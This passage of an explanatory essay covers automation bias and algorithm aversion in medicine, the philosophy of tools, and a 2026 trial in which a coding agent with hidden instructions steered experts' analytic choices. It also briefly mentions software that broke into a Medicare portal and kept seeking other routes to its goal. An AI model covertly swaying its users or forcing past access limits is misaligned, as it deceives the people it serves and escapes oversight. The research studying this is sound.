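- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Suppose a radiologist decides whether each of 200 scans needs a follow-up, yes or no, and initially disagrees with the software on 40. The software is right on 30 of these, and the radiologist switches to its answer on 18, so relative AI reliance is 18/30 = 0.6. The radiologist is right on the other 10 and keeps the original answer on 7, so relative self-reliance is 7/10 = 0.7. A perfect reviewer would score 1 on both. Under-reliance lowers the first ratio, and over-reliance lowers the second.

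The ratios describe how a person responds to advice, but they don't by themselves show whether the advice helped. This radiologist corrected 18 mistakes and made 3 new ones. If the software had been right in only 10 of the 40 disagreements, a radiologist with the same ratios would have corrected 6 mistakes and made 9 new ones.

For estimates, such as the width of a nodule, researchers often use the weight of advice:

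weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a radiologist measures a nodule at 8 millimetres, sees that the software measured 12, and settles on 9. The radiologist has given the software's advice a weight of (9 − 8)/(12 − 8) = 0.25. Ignoring the advice would give a weight of 0, and adopting it completely would give 1. The weight doesn't measure who was right. A weight of 0.25 is too low if the nodule is really 12 millimetres wide and too high if it is 8.

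Both measures require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, which may change how they behave. Someone who has already called a scan clear has a reason to defend that answer. Most radiologists see the software's box as soon as they open the scan, so they have no earlier answer to defend, and the measures may therefore understate automation bias in ordinary work. Researchers haven't agreed on a standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, describes three main approaches and finds little research on whether they are valid across different kinds of task.

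The two ratios are still worth separating, because a change that improves one can worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples accepted more correct advice than people whose explanations only listed the features behind the AI's answer. But they stood by their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates are very imprecise (the first gain could be anything from 0.3 to 32.9 per cent), though a gain on one ratio and a loss on the other is what one would expect if the examples simply made the AI more persuasive.

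A November 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found something similar with explanations in ordinary language. The explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overruled wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment found no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Appropriate reliance can rise without that ability improving, because if an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will improve the average.

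### Doctors who followed wrong advice

Doctors were making these errors long before modern AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study of mammograms (breast X-rays) in which experienced physicians failed to overrule a computer's wrong advice in 33 to 48 per cent of cases. In a 2003 study, physicians read heart tracings more accurately when a computer gave them correct advice, but wrong advice made them far less accurate than they were with no advice.

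The best-known study of radiologists is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious the breast tissue looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. The researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

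| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a wrong suggestion when it rated the tissue as more suspicious than it was.

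The same figures show that radiologists were not just copying the suggestions, because they also got about one in five mammograms wrong when the suggestion was right. In a set where 30 per cent of suggestions were wrong, these rates imply that the inexperienced group would get about 62 per cent of mammograms right, the moderately experienced group about 64 per cent and the very experienced group about 71 per cent. Accepting every suggestion would give 70 per cent, so only the very experienced group would do better than the machine, by about one percentage point.

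These numbers are not a reliable guide to what would happen in a real clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI system. They also chose how often the suggestions were wrong. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without one. Some of their errors may have had nothing to do with the suggestions.

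In a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened blood vessels, in the same 20 cases with and without AI. In some cases the AI had marked a harmless variation in a vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these cases as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 per cent with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60 to 47 per cent, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63 per cent.

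Experience protected the readers in the aneurysm study completely, but the radiologists in Dratsch's study only partly. However, each percentage in the aneurysm study comes from 30 readings, too few to conclude that experts are immune. The tasks also differed. An expert who knows what a normal branching vessel looks like can dismiss a mark on it with some confidence, whereas neighbouring categories on a scale of suspicion can be hard to tell apart even without a machine's suggestion.

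Language models add another difficulty because they give reasons as well as answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each physician worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (the 2024 model GPT-4o). One group got suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers put serious clinical errors into the suggestions for three cases.

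Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians who got error-free suggestions averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got flawed ones averaged 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The gap was probably wider on the three cases with errors, since the averages also include the three without.

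The European AI Act relies partly on competent, trained reviewers, but these physicians still made errors after 20 hours of training. The training may have prevented some errors, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained group. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it measures the harm of wrong suggestions compared with right ones and does not show whether physicians would do better without the system.

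### Radiologists who neglected a better AI

In 2024 five radiology societies issued a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that warned their members about both automation bias and the opposite tendency, to reject what an algorithm offers. The evidence for the second tendency is just as relevant to a hospital, because a radiologist can miss a disease by ignoring a correct warning as well as by accepting a false all-clear.

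In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays from real patients and estimate how likely various conditions were. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, so they had a lot to gain from it.

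Seeing the AI's estimates did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, although seeing the clinical history did. Estimates that strongly indicated a condition was present or absent tended to help, while uncertain estimates tended to make diagnoses worse. The radiologists also took longer when they had the AI's estimates.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence by the rules of probability. Suppose you read an X-ray and think there is a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then reports a result that is 16 times as likely if the patient has pneumonia as if they don't. You should multiply your odds by 16, which gives 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If you give the AI's evidence half its proper weight, you multiply by the square root of 16, which is 4. That gives even odds, or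 50 per cent, and you may send a sick patient home.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists underweighted the AI in roughly this way. The radiologists also treated the AI's view as independent of their own, which can lead them to give it too much weight. If a radiologist and the AI are both reacting to the same faint shadow, the AI's agreement adds less than that of a colleague who noticed something else. A radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight when it provides new information and too much when it repeats what they have already seen.

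The researchers argued that unless radiologists can learn to correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. This conclusion depends on the radiologists being new to the system. Radiologists who had used it for a year and learned how their patients turned out might have weighed its output better.

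### Algorithm aversion

Outside medicine, the best-known evidence that people reject good machine advice is *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In most of their experiments, participants used facts from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. They could earn money for accuracy, and chose whether their earnings would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Some had first seen a series of the model's forecasts and how each turned out.

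Seeing the model at work made people less willing to choose it, even though it had outperformed the human forecaster and many of them had watched it do so. When people saw the model make mistakes, they lost confidence in it faster than they did in a person who made similar ones. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Putting a human in the loop may therefore make a system more acceptable to its users without improving its results.

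In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people identical advice and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. By the weight-of-advice measure, ordinary participants relied on it more when they thought it came from an algorithm, so the aversion is not a general dislike of machines. Unlike participants in the 2015 experiments, they hadn't seen the algorithm fail. Professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

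### Whether people and AI do better together

Researchers can find an experiment to support almost any view of human review, so it helps to average over many. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, does this with 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

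On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. A hospital that will always have a radiologist read its scans should care mostly about the first result, which favours buying the software. The second result matters when an agency could let the software decide by itself, because it suggests that adding a reviewer often reduces accuracy.

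The average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI, by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent.

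They suggest this happens because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. Someone who knows birds can see when the AI has confused two species, but a person who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no basis for overruling the AI and will do it at the wrong times.

This affects who should review what, because AI is now better than people at many more tasks than in 2023. Unless reviewers have information the machine lacks, more of them will be like the people looking at hotel reviews. However, the averages come mostly from decisions with a known answer. Only about a tenth of the results came from tasks in which people and AI created something, such as a text or a picture. Those tasks showed a small gain for the combination, but it could have been chance.

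### What decides which error people make

The same person can trust a machine too much in one case and too little in another. A radiologist who moves halfway towards every suggestion will move too little towards the good ones and too much towards the bad ones. The Greek teachers did something like this when they corrected a harsh grade only about halfway.

A reviewer's general trust in the AI mainly affects which of the two errors is more common. A warning that the AI makes mistakes may lead people to reject more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice, and praise for the AI does the reverse. To reduce both errors, a reviewer needs some way to tell when the AI is likely to be wrong. Very experienced readers in the aneurysm study could do this because they knew the harmless variations that the software mistook for disease. The radiologists in Agarwal's study could do it to some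 extent by using the clinical history, which the AI hadn't seen.

How much people trust a system depends heavily on the mistakes they have seen it make. One failure usually lowers trust more than one success raises it, which fits the business forecasting students who abandoned a good model. In Dratsch's experiment, by contrast, the radiologists began with ten correct suggestions in a row, and nobody told them when later ones were wrong. Hospitals are usually closer to Dratsch's experiment. A radiologist who misses a tumour because the software marked nothing may learn of it two years later or never, so the mistake doesn't lower their trust.

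Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) report in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. This seems to conflict with Dietvorst's finding that people abandon an algorithm as soon as they see it err. One possible reason is that anyone can compare a numerical forecast with the actual number, while a doctor has to interpret the evidence, and the AI's suggestion can influence that interpretation.

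Reviewers' existing beliefs also affect how they respond to AI suggestions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, describes physicians who reject correct suggestions that contradict their first impression and accept wrong ones that agree with it. Accepting wrong suggestions is more dangerous for human review, because the doctor and the machine seem to have confirmed each other. The review adds that experience may make physicians harder to persuade when the machine is right. Experience would then reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, and a hospital that tested its senior staff only on the software's errors would miss the increase in under-reliance.

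How easily people catch an AI's mistake also depends on the kind of output. A wrong box on a scan gives the radiologist a specific place to examine, but when the AI misses a tumour, they have to search the whole image. The students had the same problem with the silent gauges. It gets worse as failures become rarer, because each search is less likely to find anything.

Finally, some reviewers may follow the machine because it is safer for them. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research showing that doctors who disagree with an AI system could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If a radiologist overrules a warning and the patient turns out to have cancer, the patient's lawyer can show the court that warning. A radiologist who doubts a warning may therefore order the biopsy anyway, and training on the software's weaknesses would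 not change that decision.

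## The argument that a tool changes its user

Many experiments on automation bias take a person's first answer as given and measure how far the machine's advice moves it. Some philosophers of technology argue that using a tool can change the first answer too, because regular use changes what people notice, what choices they face and perhaps what they want. If so, a tool is not neutral between its user's ends and partly shapes them. Most people still talk as if tools were neutral. Crul (2023), in *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse*, describes companies and governments that regard AI as neutral and ask only about its users' intentions.

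### Machines that settle political questions

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) attacked the habit of seeing technologies as "neutral tools that can be used well or poorly". Winner used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people. A design can change those arrangements before anyone puts the technology to its stated use, so people who judge only the uses miss the change.

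Winner's most famous example concerns Robert Moses, who built New York's roads and parks from the 1920s to the 1970s. Some bridges over Long Island's parkways had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses were twelve feet tall. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses ordered low bridges to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who usually travelled by public transport, away from the public park at Jones Beach.

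The evidence for the story is weaker than its fame suggests. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls it "counterfactual" and traces it to two interviews in Caro's book, one with a planner speaking almost half a century after the event. Buses could also reach the beaches by other roads. The sociologist Bruno Latour, in a column from the archive of the architecture magazine Domus (*Bruno Latour*, 2022), accepts that Moses meant to keep trucks off the parkways but calls the claim about buses "pure ideology". Latour adds that technologies drift from what their designers intended. Architects in nineteenth-century Paris, for example, built back stairs to separate servants from the families they served, and did not expect students to use them later.

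Winner's argument doesn't depend on the Moses example, though. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for a factory in Chicago. They made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled workers could run them, so McCormick could get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, once the union was gone. A defender of neutrality can accept all this, because McCormick used the machines as a means to his own end, and another owner could have bought the same machines for a different reason.

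Winner's tomato harvester is harder to explain in this way. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cuts the plants and shakes off the fruit in one pass, and bred harder, less tasty tomatoes to survive the shaking. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could justify. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although the remaining growers produced more tomatoes in total. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody had plotted this, and advice to use the harvester well would not have helped small growers, who could not justify the price however good their intentions.

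Small growers might have shared harvesters, or the state might have compensated the workers, and Winner accepts that most technologies leave room for such choices. He makes a stronger claim about only a few, such as the atom bomb, which he says needs a strict chain of command whoever owns it. With the rest, he argues, people have the most choice when they first adopt a technology, and less once they have bought the equipment and formed habits around it. He therefore compares design decisions to laws. A hospital that has planned its staffing around a nodule detector for two years will find the decision to adopt it hard to reverse.

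But the harvester did the most harm to people who never used it, so showing that a device changes its own user requires a different argument.

### How ultrasound changed pregnancy

The philosopher Don Ihde argued that technology mediates nearly all human perception, through things as ordinary as eyeglasses and telephones. He used the term "hermeneutic relation" for cases where a device produces a picture or reading that the user has to interpret. A radio telescope, for example, makes an image from radiation that astronomers can't see, so they can't check the image against their own eyesight.

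*Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008) applied this idea to moral decisions. The Dutch health system at the time offered pregnant couples two routine ultrasound scans. The first, at 10 to 12 weeks, dated the pregnancy and estimated the risk of Down's syndrome, based partly on the thickness of the fetus's neck fold. The second, at 20 weeks, looked for physical defects. Abortion was legal until week 24 under certain conditions, so parents still had time to act on the result.

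The scan affects how parents see the fetus. At 11 weeks it is about 8.5 centimetres long, but on the screen it looks as big as a newborn. The picture leaves out the mother's body. Once the parents know the fetus's sex, they can start calling it by name. Verbeek argues that the image leads people to regard the fetus as a person, while the measurements present it as a patient who may have something wrong.

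The scan also gives the parents decisions to make. If the estimated risk of Down's syndrome is high, they can find out for certain only through amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus. Verbeek puts the risk that this test will cause a miscarriage at about 1 in 250. If 1,000 couples whose scans put the risk of Down's syndrome at 1 in 500 have the test, about four will lose a pregnancy because of it, and about two will learn that their child has the condition. Those two couples must then decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Few couples have a view on whether certainty is worth the risk of miscarriage until the scan requires them to form one.

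Parents can't return to the old situation by refusing the scan. Where most people have it, refusing is also a choice, and others may think it irresponsible. Even couples who want only a due date may find themselves studying the practitioner's face. The scan is neutral only in the sense that it doesn't favour one decision, since it can encourage abortion by revealing a defect or discourage it by strengthening the parents' attachment. It still turns something that used to happen to people into something they must decide.

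An instrumentalist can point out that people arranged all of this. Officials chose to offer the scan at 20 weeks, legislators set the limit for abortion, and other people's opinions make it awkward to refuse. The same machine would have had less effect in a country with different laws and customs. That is true, but a couple can't use the scanner without the laws and customs around it. A radiologist with a nodule detector is in a similar position. Without the software, a radiologist can pass over a faint spot and nobody records a decision. Once the software has printed "probable nodule" beside the spot, a radiologist who passes over it may have to justify disagreeing.

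Verbeek also concludes that moral agency is spread across people and devices. The ultrasound case doesn't establish this. The scan changed what the parents saw and what they could choose, but they still made the choice. Verbeek's own advice relies on their ability to choose. Parents can ask only for the due date, accept the risk estimate but refuse amniocentesis, or decline the scan altogether. Verbeek describes this deliberate way of dealing with a technology as a form of freedom, and the parents seem to be the ones who exercise it.

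### Notebooks and the extended mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, go further and argue that an object outside the body can be part of its user's mind. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination but about 300 with a button, including the time to choose the button. Players rotate shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they will fit. If the same process took place in the head, everyone would call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason why the location should matter.

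They then describe two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook that he takes everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she thought about it. They name four features that make the notebook work like a memory:

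- Otto almost always consults it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he reads in it automatically.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is there.

They are less sure that the fourth is necessary.

On this view, relying on outside aids is a normal part of human thinking. Clark applied it to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he described building "hybrid thinking systems" as part of human nature. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a mind is healthy only when it works unaided, but it doesn't show that every aid is good. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) also start from extended cognition, but warn that generative AI may replace some of students' own mental activity.

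A chatbot's answer also differs from an entry in Otto's notebook. Otto wrote down the address because he already believed it, whereas someone who asks a chatbot may receive a claim they have never considered. This is more like being told something by another person than remembering it. Clark and Chalmers allowed that another person could become part of someone's mind, given enough trust, reliance and access, but in 1998 they thought the internet would usually fail their tests.

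Automatic acceptance creates a problem for human review. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who has written down 51st Street by mistake and so walks to the wrong place. The notebook counts as his memory partly because he relies on it without checking. A radiologist who trusted the software in the same way might have extended their mind, but would repeat all the software's mistakes. A reviewer who is meant to catch mistakes has to treat the system as something outside their own mind, at least some of the time.

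Generative AI may also affect what people mean to say. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for creative work that falls between what a person intends and what outside processes contribute. For example, an official might start a letter refusing a benefit with only a rough idea of the reason, see a sentence suggested by a language model, and think, "Yes, that's what I meant." The official may have had no definite meaning beforehand to compare it with. Someone who types 12 × 17 into a calculator, by contrast, already knows exactly what they are asking.

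### The argument applied to AI

Put together, these ideas suggest an argument about the language models that many people now consult at work:

1. The system selects much of what its user considers.
2. It supplies reasons as well as answers.
3. It adapts what it produces to the user.
4. It does this for many people at once.
5. Regular use can therefore change what people believe and want, as well as helping them get what they wanted already.

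One objection is that books, maps and calculators shape thought too. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, a 2026 paper on advanced learners, notes that writing, notebooks and calculators have long been part of how people remember, compare and decide. If the argument shows only that AI shapes thought as these older tools do, it gives no special reason to worry about AI.

Tools selected information for their users long before language models did. A road atlas leaves out most footpaths, so people who plan a trip with one are likely to drive. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give a less innocent example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*. Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, then mixed just enough good grain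 into poor grain to sell it at a better grade. Farmers felt robbed, but found it hard to organise against a system that looked so technical. Language models make the selection harder to notice. Everyone with the same atlas has the same omissions in front of them, and a walker can complain to the publisher. A model makes a new selection for each question, and often only one person sees it.

Books also give reasons, but an author has to write them before knowing what a particular reader will doubt. A language model can answer the doubt as soon as the reader types it. This can be useful, and the paper on advanced learners points out that an AI's response may lead a student to reframe a problem or reconsider an assumption. But people often test an answer by asking for the reasons behind it, and that safeguard is weaker when the same system produces both. In the experiment from November 2026,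 explanations did not clearly help people tell good advice from bad.

Books and maps don't adapt to their readers, although teachers and salespeople do. *Material for Thought* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) compares generative AI with a potter's clay. Clay resists the potter's hands but "has no agenda of its own", whereas language models tend towards agreement and tidy endings. Andersson and Elmqvist built a writing program called Loom, in which language models play a story's characters. If the characters settle their quarrel too soon, the writer can add an event to the story, such as a power cut or a letter falling from someone's coat. A novelist can see that a scene has become dull, but an official who shows a model a draft decision may take its agreement as confirmation.

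Printers and broadcasters reached many people at once long before language models did. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) ask whether these models will make culture more uniform. Models tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare ones, which could push people towards the usual answer. The sociologist Max Weber had a similar worry about bureaucracies. But John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would expose people to other ways of life, and Farrell and colleagues think models could do the same if developers built them to represent different perspectives and debate one another.

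Each of the four steps existed before, but the combination is new. A doctor gives reasons and adapts them to the patient, but sees only a few dozen people a day. A textbook can reach a million students, but it contains the same reasons for all of them. Social media feeds adapt to millions of users, but mostly by selecting from things other people have made. A language model can write a different argument for each of its users.

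A slanted doctor misleads only that doctor's patients, but a slanted model could mislead millions of people. The slant may also be harder to spot than a textbook's, because critics of a textbook can all read the same page, while a model words its answers differently for different people. Two people comparing answers might not notice the slant they share. However, a single model is easier to test and correct than ten thousand doctors, because researchers can ask it the same question as often as they like and its developer can fix it for everyone.

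Anyone who can correct a model also has power over the people who rely on it. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If someone depends on a chatbot as Otto depended on his notebook, a developer who changes its answers comes close to changing that person's memory.

The four steps explain how AI could change its users, but not how much it does. The size of the change depends on how often people use AI and what they ask it, and can only be known by measuring it.

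### Influence without an agent

Ultrasound scanners and road atlases influence people too, and few would call them agents, so being able to change people's minds in this way does not seem enough to make something an agent. It is enough on the lowest of Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's three levels, where a thing acts if it changes what happens. But a speed bump also acts by that definition, so calling something an agent no longer distinguishes it from a tool.

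Farrell and colleagues offer a third view, that large models are cultural and social technologies. A cultural technology, as Shalizi (2025) defines it, changes how culture passes from one mind to another, as writing, printing and sound recording did. A social technology, such as a market or a bureaucracy, condenses what many people know into something others can use. If a harvest fails, the price of bread rises, and shoppers buy less bread without knowing about the harvest. Such summaries always leave something out. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to the instability building in housing.

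On this view, language models influence people much as prices do. A price has no intentions, but it can change what a family eats or what a student decides to study. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's outputs. The letter will probably follow their conventions, whether or not those suit the job. This adds to Sarkar's point about hidden labour, since the people who deserve some of the credit are also a source of the influence.

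Farrell and colleagues suggest that people imagine agents because large social systems are hard to think about. Stories have always used invented characters to pass on information, and they call chatbots "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit". People also talk about markets and states as if they had wishes.

This argument explains well how AI can influence people without being an agent, but it is less convincing as a reason to deny that any AI system is one. Farrell and colleagues compared language models with library card catalogues in March 2025, but allowed that future systems might be more like agents. The software that broke into the Medicare portal in June 2026 kept looking for another way to reach its goal, which no card catalogue does. A system could also be an agent and pass on culture, as a newspaper columnist does.

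Their comparison also has practical value, because societies dealt with the effects of printing and markets without having to decide whether either had intentions. They used editors, peer review and libel law for printing, and deposit insurance and financial regulators for markets. People had to campaign for these institutions and keep revising them.

### Whether AI is "just a tool"

In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, Shneiderman (2026) quotes an exchange with Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information. Before a conference in March 2026, Shneiderman wrote to Shah that only people have intentions and that any computer is "just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah agreed that this was "correct at the ontological level", meaning as an account of what kind of thing AI is. Shah liked the word "supertool" but thought that "just a tool" might "understate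 the practical stakes". According to Shah, AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what their users believe they know, make them less motivated to learn, and confuse people about who deserves credit for knowledge and who is accountable for it.

Shah's objection is to the word "just", which implies that the tool leaves its user unchanged. Sarkar (2025) also keeps the word "tool" in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*, but warns that AI systems may affect how people think, learn and build skills. Instrumentalists can accept this if they give up the claim that tools are neutral, which some of them, such as Margaryan, already doubt.

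Shah's explanation of the three effects, that people deploy AI systems as if the systems had agency, is more doubtful. It may well explain the confusion over credit and accountability, since a chatbot that writes "I think" looks like an author. But a tool can change its users without being presented as an agent, as the ultrasound scanner did. A chatbot with no name that never wrote "I" would still select what its users read and give reasons for it.

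Shneiderman wants to replace the blank prompt box with a control panel where people choose a goal, style, tone and format from lists. ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about, so the panel would show people options they might otherwise miss. It would also make the system look less like a person. But the panel would also narrow users' choices, because someone who sees "critical", "optimistic" and "sarcastic" on a list of tones will probably pick one of them. And a user who asks for an academic, concise answer still can't see what the model left out.

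## Measured influence on opinions and judgement calls

The usual measures of reliance need a right answer, so they don't work for judgement calls, such as a statistician's choice between two defensible methods. People who call AI a tool expect the user to make these decisions. To test whether users do, researchers can change what the AI favours and see whether people's choices change with it.

### An analysis for a farm cooperative

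People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). On this view, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, and the expert decides what to measure and how to read the evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a randomised trial of this assumption in October 2026. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a data set and a coding agent and asked them for a policy recommendation. All had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what difference something made.

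The client was an invented farming cooperative that offered its members a paid advisory service. About 40 per cent of members had signed up, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. The board wanted to know whether to subsidise the service for everyone or end it. It would keep the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent, but didn't define productivity. To answer, each analyst had to make five decisions. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the two options for each.

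| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted levels |
| Farms to assess | Those that signed up | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |
| Recommendation | Roll out the service | Discontinue it |

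A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For example, if the advisers get farmers to buy more fertiliser, the yield per hectare may rise while the yield per dollar falls, and a board might reasonably care about either. Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms changed after joining with how much the other farms changed over the same period. This removes any lasting advantage the enrolled farms already had, but it assumes both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The alternative adjusts statistically for known differences between the two groups, then compares them directly. It doesn't need that assumption, but it can give a wrong answer if the farms differ in a way nobody recorded.

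新智元 explains that each of these choices could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.8.

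### Why a coin flip can measure influence

In ordinary work, an analyst and an agent might agree on a method because the agent influenced the analyst, or because both learned from the same textbooks. A coin flip distinguishes between these explanations, because neither the analyst's training nor the merits of the method can affect how the coin lands.

Suppose a share *p* of analysts would choose difference-in-differences if left alone. The agent favours that method for half of the analysts and opposes it for the other half. If the agent has no influence, the share of analysts who end up agreeing with it is:

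½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½

The answer is 50 per cent whatever *p* is. Even if nine in ten analysts would choose the same method, an agent without influence will match their choices only half the time. Researchers can therefore treat any agreement above 50 per cent as a measure of influence, without knowing which method is better.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues also report that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative, which is the same finding expressed as a gap (86 − 14 = 72). If no analyst chose an option because the agent favoured the other one, the coin toss determined about 72 per cent of the decisions. In the other 28 per cent, the analyst would have made the same choice however the coin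 landed, and half of those choices matched the agent's.

Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, KIberblick reports. The trial's own estimate is that disagreement made a switch 53 percentage points more likely than agreement did. In 77 per cent of decisions, the agent had stated its preference before the analyst took any position. KIberblick compares this with anchoring, in which the first figure mentioned in a negotiation pulls later ones towards it. Anchoring probably explains part of the result, but it doesn't explain why analysts who already had a position of their own changed sides.

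### The final recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the recommendation itself. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, with a *p*-value of 0.069. This means that if the agent had no influence, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 per cent, so the effect may not be real. The trial also tested whether an agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. That gap was 23 points, but even less certain.

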